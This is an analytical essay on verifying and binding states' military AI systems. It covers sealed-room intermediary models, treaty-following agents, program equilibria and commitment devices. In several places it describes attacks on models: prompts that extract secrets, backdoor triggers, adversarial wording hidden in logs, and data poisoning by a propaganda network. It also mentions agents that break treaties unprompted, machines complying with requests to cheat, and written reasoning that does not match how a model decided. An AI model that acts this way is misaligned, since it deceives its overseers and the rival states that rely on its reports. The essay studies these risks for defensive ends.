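An old puzzle illustrates the proposal. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, the exact wording of the question, what each may enter (a whole number) and the only permitted answers ("first" or "second"). Each enters a number in private, and both see the answer. Existing cryptography works better for a problem this simple. The proposal is meant for problems that depend on the meaning of messy documents, which cryptographic methods can't practically handle.

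One example resembles an arms inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords unsafely, and the company doesn't want to show its code. A model reads the code and the database and may answer only YES or NO.

State A and State B could use the same method as follows:

1. They choose a model and record the hash of its weights.
2. They agree on a question, such as whether State B's records show its planning system helping to prepare a first strike.
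3. State B enters the system's instructions and logs, which the room checks against hashes that State B published earlier.
4. State A enters its own secret evidence, perhaps an agent's report or an intercepted message.
5. The model compares the two and gives both states the same answer, which can only be YES, NO or UNCLEAR.
6. The room erases the files and everything the model produced while reading them. The weights stay, so that both states can examine them again.

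Step 4 would give State A a rare chance to check its intelligence without revealing it. Harack and colleagues note that a government often can't reveal its intelligence because the details would show how it got them. Suppose an agent has told State A that the planning system scheduled 300 fuel trucks for a night in March. State A cannot ask State B about the trucks without endangering the agent. The model could search State B's logs for them without State B ever learning what the search was for.

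Shumailov and colleagues imagine a particularly strict version, in which the model would be built into a chip that the parties would X-ray and compare with its blueprint. The chip's memory would lose its contents when the power went off, and a metal enclosure would block radio signals. The researchers acknowledge that current technology only partly provides the properties this needs. Protected AI chips, for example, cannot yet be guaranteed to retain nothing, so operators have to switch them off and on again. The scheme's guarantees would also be weaker than those of cryptography, because nobody can prove mathematically that a model has understood a question in ordinary language.

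In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built what they describe as the first working system of this kind. They ran three small open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, inside confidential computing hardware. The models answered questions about documents that contained some secret details. Without extra protection, prompts designed to extract those details succeeded at least 49 percent of the time, and nearly always against two of the models.

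The researchers then trained the models to resist such prompts and had another model check every answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret. This reduced leaks to between 0 and 5 percent in tests on documents and sets of private records. Checking an answer took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting one took another 29.4. By comparison, a cryptographic method they cite takes about five minutes to produce a single token with a model of similar size.

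If State A could ask a thousand open questions, a leak rate of even 1 percent would reveal about ten secrets, which is too many for war plans. Limiting the model to one of three answers is much safer. In the experiment, the filter and the judge that looked for paraphrased secrets were both copies of the same model, Qwen3-8B, so the judge could easily miss a hint that was too subtle for the filter. Every party also had to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Duddu and He left out attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

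The model has to judge correctly as well as keep information confidential. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check 1,000 solutions to a puzzle about colouring the points of a network. It recognised only 14 percent of the correct solutions. An intermediary that recognised compliance at the same rate would fail to clear about six in seven compliant states. Current models are far more capable than Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, but the two states would still need to measure their chosen model's error rates on cases like theirs before relying on it.

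### Who trained the intermediary

State A will not accept an intermediary model that State B could have trained to answer NO whenever a certain phrase appears in the logs. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already checked the model for such backdoors, but the tests of hidden behaviours showed that nobody can yet do this reliably. The states therefore still have to inspect a model, although the intermediary is easier to inspect than the original because it contains no military secrets and both states can examine everything about it.

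Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed this problem with 80,000 Hours, compares it to buying foreign software. Russia or China could search Windows for American backdoors and stop using it if they found one, but they could not be sure of finding them all. Sharing the training data, the code, and records of every change and meeting would help, because each gives a cheat another chance to slip up. Shulman doesn't think this would be enough, so he suggests that people whom each side trusts also help build, train or audit the model.

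If both states hold the weights, State B can spend months searching for wording that makes the model overlook a violation, then put that wording in its logs. Shumailov and colleagues mention this risk as a drawback of open models. The states could reduce it by approving several models and drawing one by lot only after State B had committed to its files. This would help less if the same wording worked on all of the models, as sometimes happens.

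Alternatively, each state could train its own intermediary, and both models could read the same files in the sealed room. The room would output a finding that State B had complied only if both models reached that conclusion. State B could not get a false clean result by rigging its own model, because State A's model would also have to find compliance. State A could rig its model to object every time, but this would only start a dispute, which State A could also do with human inspectors. The two models might still make the same mistake, especially if their developers had trained them on similar data.

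This arrangement works best if the two states are about equally good at AI. If State A is behind, its model might miss what State B's model could hide. Shulman answers that checking an argument is often easier than finding one. State A's weaker model could question the stronger one, demand the exact log entry behind each claim and look for contradictions. He points to an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 write programs with deliberately hidden flaws and tested ways of getting useful code without letting the flaws through. The methods helped but were not perfect, and nobody has shown that they would work against a model that a state had trained to deceive a rival.

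A verdict of YES would also be hard to act on, because State A's allies would have only a machine's one-word answer and State B would blame the model. Harack and colleagues suggest that a few human assessors whom both states accepted could then enter the sealed site, read the disputed records and report a single yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both governments could see from outside.

The assessors would leave knowing State B's secrets. They might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years or, in an extreme case, live in isolation at a guarded site. Harack and colleagues consider isolation unworkable in most situations, but think a few people might agree to it if the treaty would otherwise collapse.

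## What a clean inspection shows about future conduct

Suppose that State B passes every check. It has declared all its chips, its ministry uses the model that inspectors tested, and that model has no hidden trigger and never helps with a first strike. State A now knows that State B's AI is peaceful, but not whether State B will keep its promise.

### Why State A might attack a rival that hides nothing

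Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that missing information can explain every war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, although the two sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well after a few years. Powell therefore considered rivals who know everything about each other, and found that they can still end up fighting if power shifts from one to the other quickly enough. The rising state would like to keep the peace, partly by promising future concessions, but once it is strong it will prefer not to make them.

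An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. State A and State B have to divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes. State A would win a war now with probability 0.7, but State B is growing stronger, so State A's chance later would be only 0.3. War costs State A 0.1 in either period. Attacking now is therefore worth

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

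If State A keeps the peace, State B can give it at most the whole first prize, which is worth 1. Later, State A would get only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a war, so State B will offer it only 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to State A, and it attacks because it expects more than that from war now.

Both states could have done better. If State B gave up the first prize and 0.4 of the second, State A would get 1.4. State B would keep 0.6, which is what it expects to win in a war now, before counting its losses. But when the time came to hand over 0.4, State B could offer 0.2 instead, and State A would have to accept. State B would gain 0.2 by breaking the deal, so State A would not believe the promise.

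This calculation does not depend on the planning system's disposition. State B can gain its extra 0.2 by bargaining harder, without a surprise attack, and a system that refuses to draft first strikes would not prevent that.

The result depends on how far power shifts. If State A's later chance of winning were 0.5, peace could be worth up to 1.4 to State A, and it would have no reason to attack. The break-even point is 0.4. The result also depends on who has more bargaining power later. If war would also reduce State B's payoff by 0.1, and State A could hold out for the most that State B would concede to avoid war, State A could get 0.4 later without any promise. It would then attack only if it expected its chance of winning to fall below 0.2.

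In Powell's general version, war follows when the rising state's gain in power exceeds everything the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose war destroys a share *d* of what is at stake, and the chance of winning shifts by *D*. States that care enough about the future will fight if

*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the shift has to be larger than 25 percentage points.

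Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this account doesn't explain how fighting solves the problem. The example assumes that a victory now permanently decides who gets the later prize. If a defeated State B could recover and take back half of that prize, attacking now would be worth 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.95, and State A would choose peace.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises more practical doubts: leaders may dismiss the idea of an AI-driven shift in power as science fiction, and the two leading AI states, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons. It still says a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate. A thorough inspection could reveal that acceleration.

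### The argument that verified dispositions do not bind

The case against relying on a clean inspection has four premises:

1. State B can retrain or replace the system.
2. People in State B can overrule it.
3. State B's leaders can change, or change their minds.
4. Growing power can change what State B wants and what it can get away with.

If these four claims are true, the model's disposition today does not settle what State B will do later. All four seem true to some degree of any ordinary government, but each has a reply that limits how much it proves.

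### Replacing the system

State B could fine-tune a copy of its model within hours, and the verified system could help with the work. Patell and Guest warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that a system that would never help attack a rival might still help develop a successor that would.

An optimist could answer that State B should bind itself to one network, for instance by publishing the hash of its weights in a record that nobody can alter. Inspectors would then only need to know how that network behaves. They could learn this without understanding its internal workings, by giving it opportunities to betray a partner and watching what it did. Scrutinising a network may also be easier than hiding an intention in it.

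This reply is right about the network. If State B really left a decision to a fixed model, State A could learn most of what it wanted to know by checking the model's behaviour. But a public hash only records which network State B has promised to use. State A would be relying on a new promise ("we will keep using this model") from the same government whose old promise it doubted. State B could also make arrangements outside the network before the inspection, such as giving sealed orders to a second planning staff.

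The new promise is still better than the old one, because a swap leaves a mismatch that inspectors can find, while a change of mind leaves no evidence. To make the promise fully credible, State B would need a device that prevented the swap.

### Overruling the system

State B has promised that a person makes every decision to use force. The better it keeps this part of its promise, the less State A can infer from the model about State B's future conduct, because a person who is free to reject the model's recommendations can order an attack despite a recommendation not to.

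Such decisions can change within hours. Powell recounts that on the afternoon of 25 August 1939, Hitler ordered the attack on Poland for the next day. He cancelled the order less than four hours later, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. A week later he attacked anyway. An accurate assessment of his staff's planning tools that summer would not have predicted these decisions.

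People may also overrule a system whose advice is good for the country. In another of Powell's models, a ruling party fights because victory would help it stay in office. Suppose whichever party holds power keeps 80 percent of the country's share of the stake and the other party gets 20 percent. State B's ruling party has a 40 percent chance of staying in power in peacetime and a 90 percent chance after a victory. State B would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, which would destroy a tenth of the stake.

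For State B as a whole, war is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so any larger peaceful share is better than fighting. But the ruling party expects 0.54 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.40, from war, and *x* × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.44*x* from a peaceful share *x*. It would therefore need a share of about 0.91 to prefer peace, while State A would rather fight than concede more than 0.64. Even if a planning system correctly advised that war was bad for the country, the ruling party would not want to follow that advice.

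The best reply is that ignoring a system makes an attack harder to carry out. If State B's army relies on the planning system to schedule fuel, transport and ammunition for thousands of units, officers doing this by hand would be slower and make more mistakes, and more of them would have to know about the plan. The system's refusal would therefore delay an attack, and the delay would grow as the army automated more work and lost the staff who could do without the system. This constrains State B, though armies have carried out surprise attacks using paper timetables.

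### New leaders and new aims

In most theories of how states signal their intentions, a state has a fixed "type", such as peaceful or aggressive, and its rival tries to work out which. Patell and Guest point out that real governments change type as their leaders and aims change, which they call the type-shift problem. Their paper is about how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its future AI, but the difficulty is the same for State B.

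They show what follows with a small model. Let *p* be the chance that a peaceful government later turns aggressive, *c* the cost of fighting a preventive war now, and *V* the loss from leaving the rival alone and suffering an attack later. The worried state keeps the peace only if

*p* ≤ *c* ÷ *V*.

If a preventive war would do State A 10 units of harm and a later attack would do it 40, State A can tolerate a 25 percent chance that State B turns aggressive. Suppose inspections have proved that State B is peaceful today, but there is a 5 percent chance each year that its government turns aggressive. The chance that this happens is about 23 percent within five years (1 − 0.95⁵) and 26 percent within six, so State A would be reassured for only five years even if it knew State B's present aims perfectly.

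The 5 percent is a guess, and Patell and Guest offer no data on how often governments change in this way. They argue, however, that real rivals are uncertain about much else. State A may doubt that AI will ever make State B strong enough to exploit it, or expect to catch up before State B can act. If State A thinks there is only an even chance that State B will ever be strong enough, it can tolerate a 50 percent chance that State B's aims will change, which takes 13 years to reach under the same assumptions. Until circumstances change, State B therefore has to keep State A's fear below the level at which war looks better, but it doesn't have to prove that it will be peaceful forever.

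Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can renew an assurance that would otherwise become outdated, and annual inspections might do the same.

### What power does to a promise

Patell and Guest's other difficulty, the power-shift problem, would remain even if the same people governed State B for decades. How a state behaves while its rivals can punish it may reveal little about how it will behave when they can't. Penalties also lose their force as a state grows richer. Trade sanctions that cost State B 2 percent of its income might deter it today, but perhaps not after AI had doubled its economy. The two problems can reinforce each other, because State A may suspect that the prospect of dominance will make State B's leaders more aggressive.

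A record of good behaviour is only a partial answer. If the stakes rise over time, a government that intends to cheat on the largest occasion has every reason to be honest on the small ones. (If everyone regarded small acts of honesty as worthless, cheats would stop bothering with them, and honesty would become informative again. It probably has some value, but not much.)

Inspectors can use simulations to test how State B's planning system would behave if State B had overwhelming power, which they can't do with its ministers. They could simulate the same border dispute with State B's forces at their present strength, at twice that strength, and against an opponent that had disarmed. If the system became more willing to plan an attack as the odds improved, State A would have learned about a danger that no present-day crisis would reveal. If the system stayed peaceful throughout, State A would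 know this about the system but would still have to guess about the ministers.

A more useful reply is that State B's rise may be visible and partly a matter of choice. Suppose that State A's chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.3 only if State B finished training a much more capable military model. Compute accounting might reveal a training run of that size while it was under way. The two states could then agree to limit the run, keeping State A's later chance above the 0.4 at which attacking stops being worthwhile. Inspection would then reduce the commitment problem by helping to limit the shift in power, whatever State B intended. It couldn't do this if State B were rising because of ordinary economic growth or better algorithms that need few chips.

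### Swap time and warning time

Even if State B can break its promise, State A may be able to respond before State B benefits, which is all that Nitze's standard for effective verification requires. State A is safe if

time to notice + time to respond < time State B needs to profit from the breach.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a condition like this to two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. In its example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late, but 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and resumes as well. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, so a 32 percent chance is enough to make cheating worse than keeping the pause. Continued monitoring can therefore discourage a breach that no test of current intentions could rule out,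 if the other side is able and willing to respond.

But the time available for detection shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a cheat who starts later advances faster. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up. After one year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and in the example it stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. These figures are illustrative and apply to a secret advance in capability; swapping one model for another would be far quicker. A 32 percent chance of discovery also means that a cheat who tries anyway will succeed about two times in three, which State A would hardly accept if the breach were a surprise attack.

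State B has several ways to go back on its promise, at very different speeds:

| What State B does | Time it needs | What would give State A warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the instructions | Seconds | Continuous monitoring of the working machines |
| Fine-tunes a copy of the model | About five hours on one server | Frequent checks of the weights in use |
| Trains a new large model | About 90 days | Compute accounting and monthly visits |
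| Builds a new data centre | About four months at best | Satellite images, if the site is large enough |
| Withdraws from the agreement | The notice period | State B's own announcement |

The figure for data centres comes from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which gives about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far. The same paper notes that many treaties let a state withdraw, sometimes only if it explains the extraordinary events that led it to do so. A four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86 agreements. A government that withdrew lawfully would give State A far more warning than one that quietly changed a file.

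On these figures, State A would usually lose a race to detect the swap, but State B gains nothing from the swap until it uses the new system. Suppose State B then needs 21 days to move fuel, bridging equipment and ammunition to the border. State A detects the movement by satellite after 7 days and needs another 10 to get its forces ready. They are ready on day 17, with four days to spare, even if no inspector discovers the swap. An inspector who reported the swap on the first day would give State A six more days.

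If better planning let State B prepare in 10 days, State A's forces would be a week late without the inspector's report and a day late with it. State A could avoid being late by keeping more forces ready, but it hoped inspection would spare it that expense.

Some attacks would allow no warning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses chips that would enforce agreed rules, argues that if states could verify compliance almost in real time, a state that cheated would have to complete a decisive move within perhaps hours. That would be too little time for an invasion, but it might be enough for AI agents to attack State A's computer networks, so State A would need defences that work without warning.

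### What inspection does solve

A clean result still has some value because it reduces the private information problem, both when State B is hiding something and when neither government knows how the planning system would behave.

Even a modest gain in information may be enough to prevent a war. Suppose State A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that State B is planning an attack now. If it isn't, there is a 5 percent chance each year that it will turn aggressive, or about 19 percent over four years. The total risk is about 27 percent. Suppose also that only half of the governments planning an attack would use the AI system for it. A flawless inspection that found no such plan would reduce the chance of a present plan from 10 to about 5 percent, and the total risk to about 23 percent. If State A would fight a preventive war at any risk above 25 percent, that reduction would be enough to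 prevent the war.

Better information can also make a state more willing to fight. In 1938, Powell notes, a senior British official wrote that Germany's absorption of Austria and the Sudetenland might or might not be the start of an expansion eastwards. By August 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of "accommodating" Hitler. Britain was better informed and therefore more willing to fight. Similarly, inspectors who found that State B was preparing for conquest would remove State A's uncertainty without making peace more likely.

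Inspection might help most with a different cause of war, the cost of staying prepared. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, would lead to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell shows that, for patient states, at least one side will prefer war if fighting would destroy less than the two together spend on defence. If war would destroy 10 percent of their combined resources and defence takes 12 percent, one of them has a reason to attack even if power isn't shifting. If reliable inspections let them cut defence to 8 percent, that reason disappears, as long as neither gains much by striking first. State A would need only enough warning to rearm in time, even if it doubted that State B would always be peaceful.

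## Making an inspected AI system bind its owner

State B could pass every inspection, then spend five hours fine-tuning a different copy of its planning system and use that copy instead. To make its promise binding, State B would need a device that made this swap impossible, useless or too costly. Game theorists have studied an idealised version of such a device, in which the promise enforces itself.

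### Programs that read each other

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two rival states, both choose at the same time whether to stand their forces down (cooperate) or prepare an attack (defect). With the payoffs that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, each state gets 2 if both stand down and 0 if both prepare. If only one prepares, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each state therefore gains 1 by preparing, whatever the other does, so both prepare and get 0.

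In Tennenholtz's (2004) version of the game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that he defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by replacing their own. Governments can't read the reasoning of each other's cabinets this way, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that people cannot.

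The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program matches it character for character, and otherwise defects. If both states submit CliqueBot, both stand down and get 2. If State B submits a program that attacks, State A's program prepares too, and State B gets 0. State B therefore has no reason to switch, even though the game is played only once and nobody punishes cheating afterwards.

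CliqueBot is brittle, because two peaceful programs whose code differs by a single character would defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison of code with a proof. Its programs can cooperate when they prove that the other side will cooperate with them. This looks circular when such a program meets its own copy, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

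A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this circularity. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

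Small changes to the rule can have surprising results. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch and colleagues, 2022) warns that the outcome can be counterintuitive even when both programs are fully specified. Among the pairings it left open was DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate, against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, in their formal system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Either program might sound like a sensible policy for a peaceful state, but a state that chose CupodBot would get −1 against DupocBot, because CupodBot cooperates when it finds no proof that the other program will defect.

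Proving such things is also laborious. Duclaux and colleagues had language models write most of their formal proofs, which a separate program checked. The work runs to about 159,000 lines, and two pairings among the eight short programs in their main experiment still depend on an unsolved problem in logic. State B's planning system has 10¹¹ weights, and nobody can yet prove how a network of that size will act in every crisis.

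### What a self-enforcing promise assumes

CliqueBot binds State B only if State A can read the program that will act. State B must also be unable to change the program after State A reads it or to attack without using it.

The planning system fails all of these conditions. State A can copy the weights but can't read a disposition from them. If State B swapped the program after State A had committed to standing down, State B would get a payoff of 3 instead of 2. State B's general staff could also plan the attack on paper, where no program would read it.

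Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this weakness. If each player can always make its program act differently without changing what the other observes, and neither randomises, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, so both states prepare for war. Behavioural testing is one of their examples. If State A sees only how the system answers its test crises, State B can change how the system behaves in every other crisis, provided the system can distinguish the test crises from the rest.

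Partial transparency can still help. In experiments with eight programs playing a simple game, the programs could generally sustain more cooperation as each learned more about the other, though not at every step when transparency was low. The result is weak evidence of how much inspection two governments would need. Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so even states that could read each other's programs perfectly would have to agree to submit cooperative ones.

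### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that obey their government except where an act would breach a designated treaty. This approach is closer to how states already make promises.

They contrast these with "henchmen", agents that are loyal to a government but ignore the law. A henchman might break a treaty without orders because it judged this would help its government. Its rival could not tell this from a deliberate breach, so an honest government would find it harder to make believable promises. A henchman is also more useful to a dishonest government than a human officer, since it has no career to lose and is less likely to talk to a journalist. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

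Suppose that State B's logistics agent follows a treaty against preparing surprise attacks, and a general orders the night-time "exercise" near the border. In the simplest design, the agent would reason in writing before it acted:

1. It looks for possible breaches in the order and in its own plan for carrying it out. Moving bridging equipment to the border without notice is an obvious candidate.
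2. It finds the relevant clause and works through the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults related rules or the rulings of an arbitration body.
4. It estimates how likely the movement is to be a breach and compares this with the risk that the treaty allows.
5. It carries out the order or refuses, and it may suggest a lawful alternative, such as announcing the exercise first.

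Doing this for every order would be slow and expensive, so the agent might rely on quick judgement for routine orders or look up how other agents have handled similar ones.

The treaty would have to cover advice as well as action. State B's planning system is an AI advisor, so a clause that only banned it from moving troops would still let it write the timetable for moving them. The two states would also have to decide which agents to include. If the treaty covered only the defence ministry's agents, the general could ask the transport ministry's agent to move the fuel.

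### Who interprets the treaty

Each agent would interpret the treaty only to govern its own conduct, and its reading would not bind the other state. By default, the agent would follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and to consider how the parties have since applied the treaty. Alternatively, the two states could write their own rules of interpretation and appoint a body to settle disputes.

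Treaties could also leave less to interpretation. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that they could include separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables, because an AI agent can search a very long text quickly. State A and State B might list how much fuel could move towards each border crossing at night without giving notice. Inspectors could test a rule like that far more easily than a ban on "preparing an attack".

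Some clauses would remain vague, and a government would probably want its agent to choose the most favourable reading that a lawyer could defend. The two states' agents might then act differently under the same treaty. An agent might also conclude that a treaty between states doesn't apply to software, so the treaty should name the models it covers.

State B could also tamper with the evidence. It might flood the internet with false accounts of how states had applied the treaty, hoping that State A's agents would learn from them. In 2025 researchers found that a pro-Russian network was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least 33 percent of the time. Agents that accepted only authenticated records would be harder to fool.

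AI systems show promising but uneven legal skill. In a 2025 international law competition, judges gave AI-written submissions average to superior marks without knowing that AI had written them, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. In another study, models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary international law, then used a different method to reach their answers. An agent's written reasoning may therefore not show why it approved an order. Rather than rely on that reasoning, the two states could test the agents on many disputed cases until both accepted the answers.

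### Assurance and responsibility

Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents would reduce the need for intrusive inspections. That seems optimistic in State B's case. State A would no longer have to guess what State B's ministers intended, but it would still have to check that every working agent followed the treaty and that State B had no other agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that publishing the agents' instructions would not remove the need for these checks. They also consider today's agents too brittle for this role.

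If an agent broke the treaty, State B might claim that the software acted on its own. International law does not yet automatically treat an AI agent's acts as those of the state that uses it. Making agents legal persons under international law would be one remedy, but it would separate them from the government whose promise they were supposed to keep. Maas and Olasunkanmi prefer to extend existing rules, under which a state is responsible for those who act on its instructions or under its control. An agent that runs on State B's computers and takes orders from its officers seems to fit this description. Some lawyers object that an act of state must involve a human being, so the treaty should settle the point explicitly.

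Clear responsibility would help State A justify penalties afterwards, but it would do little to stop a government that expected to win a war before anyone imposed them.

### Locks, deposits and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest examine several other devices, most of them for a United States that wants to reassure its rivals. State B could use the same devices, with these likely effects:

| Device | Effect if State B decides to attack | What is still missing |
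|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in the model's specification | A delay of hours, while engineers retrain a copy | Training that makes models follow the specification reliably |
| Treaty-following agents | A delay, while officers do the work or install other agents | Reliable legal judgement and proof of what the working agents follow |
| Guaranteed refusal | No help from the AI, but officers could still plan the attack | Refusals that nobody can remove, and a way to rule out hidden systems |
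| Chips held in escrow | Deterrence, if State B would lose more than it gained | A willing host, and protection for the work on the chips |
| Weapons locked against first use | A delay, while State B removes the locks or uses other weapons | Sensors that can reliably tell who attacked first |
| Automatic penalties | Deterrence, and a slower attack if the penalty disables computers | A trigger that neither state can fool |

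A model specification describes how a developer wants a model to behave. A clause on sovereignty would be some evidence of State B's aims even if the state's engineers could easily remove it. State B could strengthen the clause by requiring a public process for changing it, audits of any change, and strict limits on who could use a model without it. An officer who secretly retrained a copy would bypass these safeguards, but a government that wanted to change its policy openly would have to give warning.

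Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes a later choice difficult or impossible. State B could try to ensure that its AI systems were unable to plan an attack, or that they always refused to. Removing the ability makes little sense for an army that wants help planning campaigns. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and State B could train the refusals away. Chips that enforced limits on what models could do might take several years to develop. A system that never planned an attack could still help State B invent a better weapon to use in an attack.

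Under escrow, State B would hand a third party something valuable and lose it if State B broke its promise. For example, State B could keep chips in a neutral country and use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if State B attacked. This is better than a deposit that the host returns on a fixed date, because State B could wait until that date to attack.

The deposit has to be worth at least as much to State B as what State B would gain by cheating. If State B thought it had an even chance of getting the chips back by force, the deposit would have to be worth twice the gain. Even all 20,000 of its chips would cost only $600 million to replace, which is unlikely to deter a government that expects to win territory. Losing the chips would matter more if the attack itself depended on them, but State B would be unlikely to run its war plans on chips in another country. Like other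 penalties, the deposit would also become less of a deterrent as State B grew richer.

Active shields are weapons that their owner can use only for defence. For example, State B could fit its drones with locks that disable them if they cross into State A. The United States already puts locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, although these restrain individual officers and not the government. State A would have to inspect the locks, check that nobody had removed them, and look for drones without them. The locks would also have to cover a large part of State B's forces, or State B could attack with the rest.

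A drone can determine its location far more easily than it can determine whether its country has been attacked. A lock that opened only after an attack would give State B a reason to fake an attack. State A would want to hide a real attack from the sensors so that State B's weapons stayed locked. In negotiations, each government would be tempted to propose conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A lock based on location would avoid much of this problem, but it would prevent State B's drones from striking back at bases inside State A.

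Automatic degradation would impose a penalty without anyone having to order it. For example, a switch might cut the power to State B's military data centres if sensors detected that State B had launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a partly automatic penalty. If a party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Diplomats had time to respond to such a report, but they would have none if a switch cut the power within minutes. State A might also be able to trigger the switch with false evidence just before launching its own attack.

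### The dangers of a promise nobody can break

Any device that made State B's promises believable could also make its threats believable. In Fearon's $100 game, where war is worth $30 to each state, suppose State B installs a system that nobody can switch off and that will start a war unless State B receives $69. State A would get $31 by giving in and $30 by fighting, so it gives in. If the two states would otherwise have split the money evenly, State B has gained $19 by committing first.

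State A could install the same system. If both states did so without knowing what the other had done, their demands would add up to $138, and they would go to war and get $30 each. Let *p* be the chance that the other state commits. Committing is then worth 69 − 39*p*, and waiting is worth 50 − 19*p*, so committing is better whenever *p* is below 95 percent. In the equilibrium where both states commit with the same probability, that probability is 95 percent, and they go to war in about 90 percent of games.

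Programs that read each other could prevent this collision. Each state could submit a program that split the money evenly with an identical program and otherwise went to war. A state that submitted anything else would get $30 instead of $50. But the same method would also support a split of $69 and $31, since even the state with $31 would do worse by changing its program. A stronger state might use the method to extract unfair promises that a weaker one could never take back. Patell and Guest similarly warn that once the United States could bind itself, rivals might pressure it to accept unreasonable commitments.

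Binding devices can also make mistakes permanent. Suppose the treaty counts any unannounced movement of bridging equipment as preparation for an attack, and a flood then cuts off several towns near the border. State B's agents would refuse to send the bridges. Allowing State B to change the rule quickly enough to help the towns would also allow it to change the rule before an invasion.

The problem would be worse if each AI system passed its guarantee on to its successor. Patell and Guest discuss a system that would refuse to help build a new model unless the model had the same restriction. Developers may need to change a powerful system's goals to prevent accidents, and this guarantee is designed to make that harder. Someone could also use the same method to lock in a harmful goal.

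Automatic penalties carry a similar risk. If a switch had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, it would have an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm over 20 years. State B could reduce the danger by letting an official cancel the penalty, but a government planning an attack would make sure that the official canceled it.

State B may not need a permanent lock, though. In the earlier example, State A's forces needed ten days to get ready. If State B could unlock its drones only after 30 days' public notice, State A would have time to respond, and State B could still correct a bad rule or leave the agreement. The lock would have to resist tampering for those 30 days, and State B would need enough unlocked forces to defend itself in the meantime.

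## Opening systems voluntarily as a sign of peaceful intent

Suppose no treaty exists and State B voluntarily opens some of its AI systems to inspection, hoping State A will take this as a sign of peaceful intent. State B decides what to show, when to show it and when to stop.

Voluntarily opening AI systems to a rival can be a costly signal, which is informative because a state with other intentions would lose too much by copying it. This works only if a peaceful state expects to gain more from being trusted than it loses by opening its systems, while an aggressive state expects to lose more than it gains.

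### When openness is informative

Suppose State A will launch a preventive war unless it trusts State B, and State B would lose 20 units in that war whether it is peaceful or aggressive. Being trusted is therefore worth 20 units to a peaceful State B but 40 to an aggressive one, which would also gain 20 by exploiting State A's trust later.

Either kind of state loses 10 in secrets by opening its systems. An aggressive state also risks exposing its plans. If visitors have a 25 percent chance of finding them, and exposure would mean a loss of 80 (including lost trust), the risk adds an expected loss of 20. The aggressive state's total is then 30, three times the peaceful state's loss, but each kind still has a net gain of 10 from openness. Both therefore open up, and State A learns nothing about which kind it faces.

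Openness would distinguish the peaceful state from the aggressive one only if the aggressive state lost more than 40 by opening its systems and the peaceful state lost less than 20. For that to happen with these figures, visitors would need a greater than 37.5 percent chance of finding the plan.

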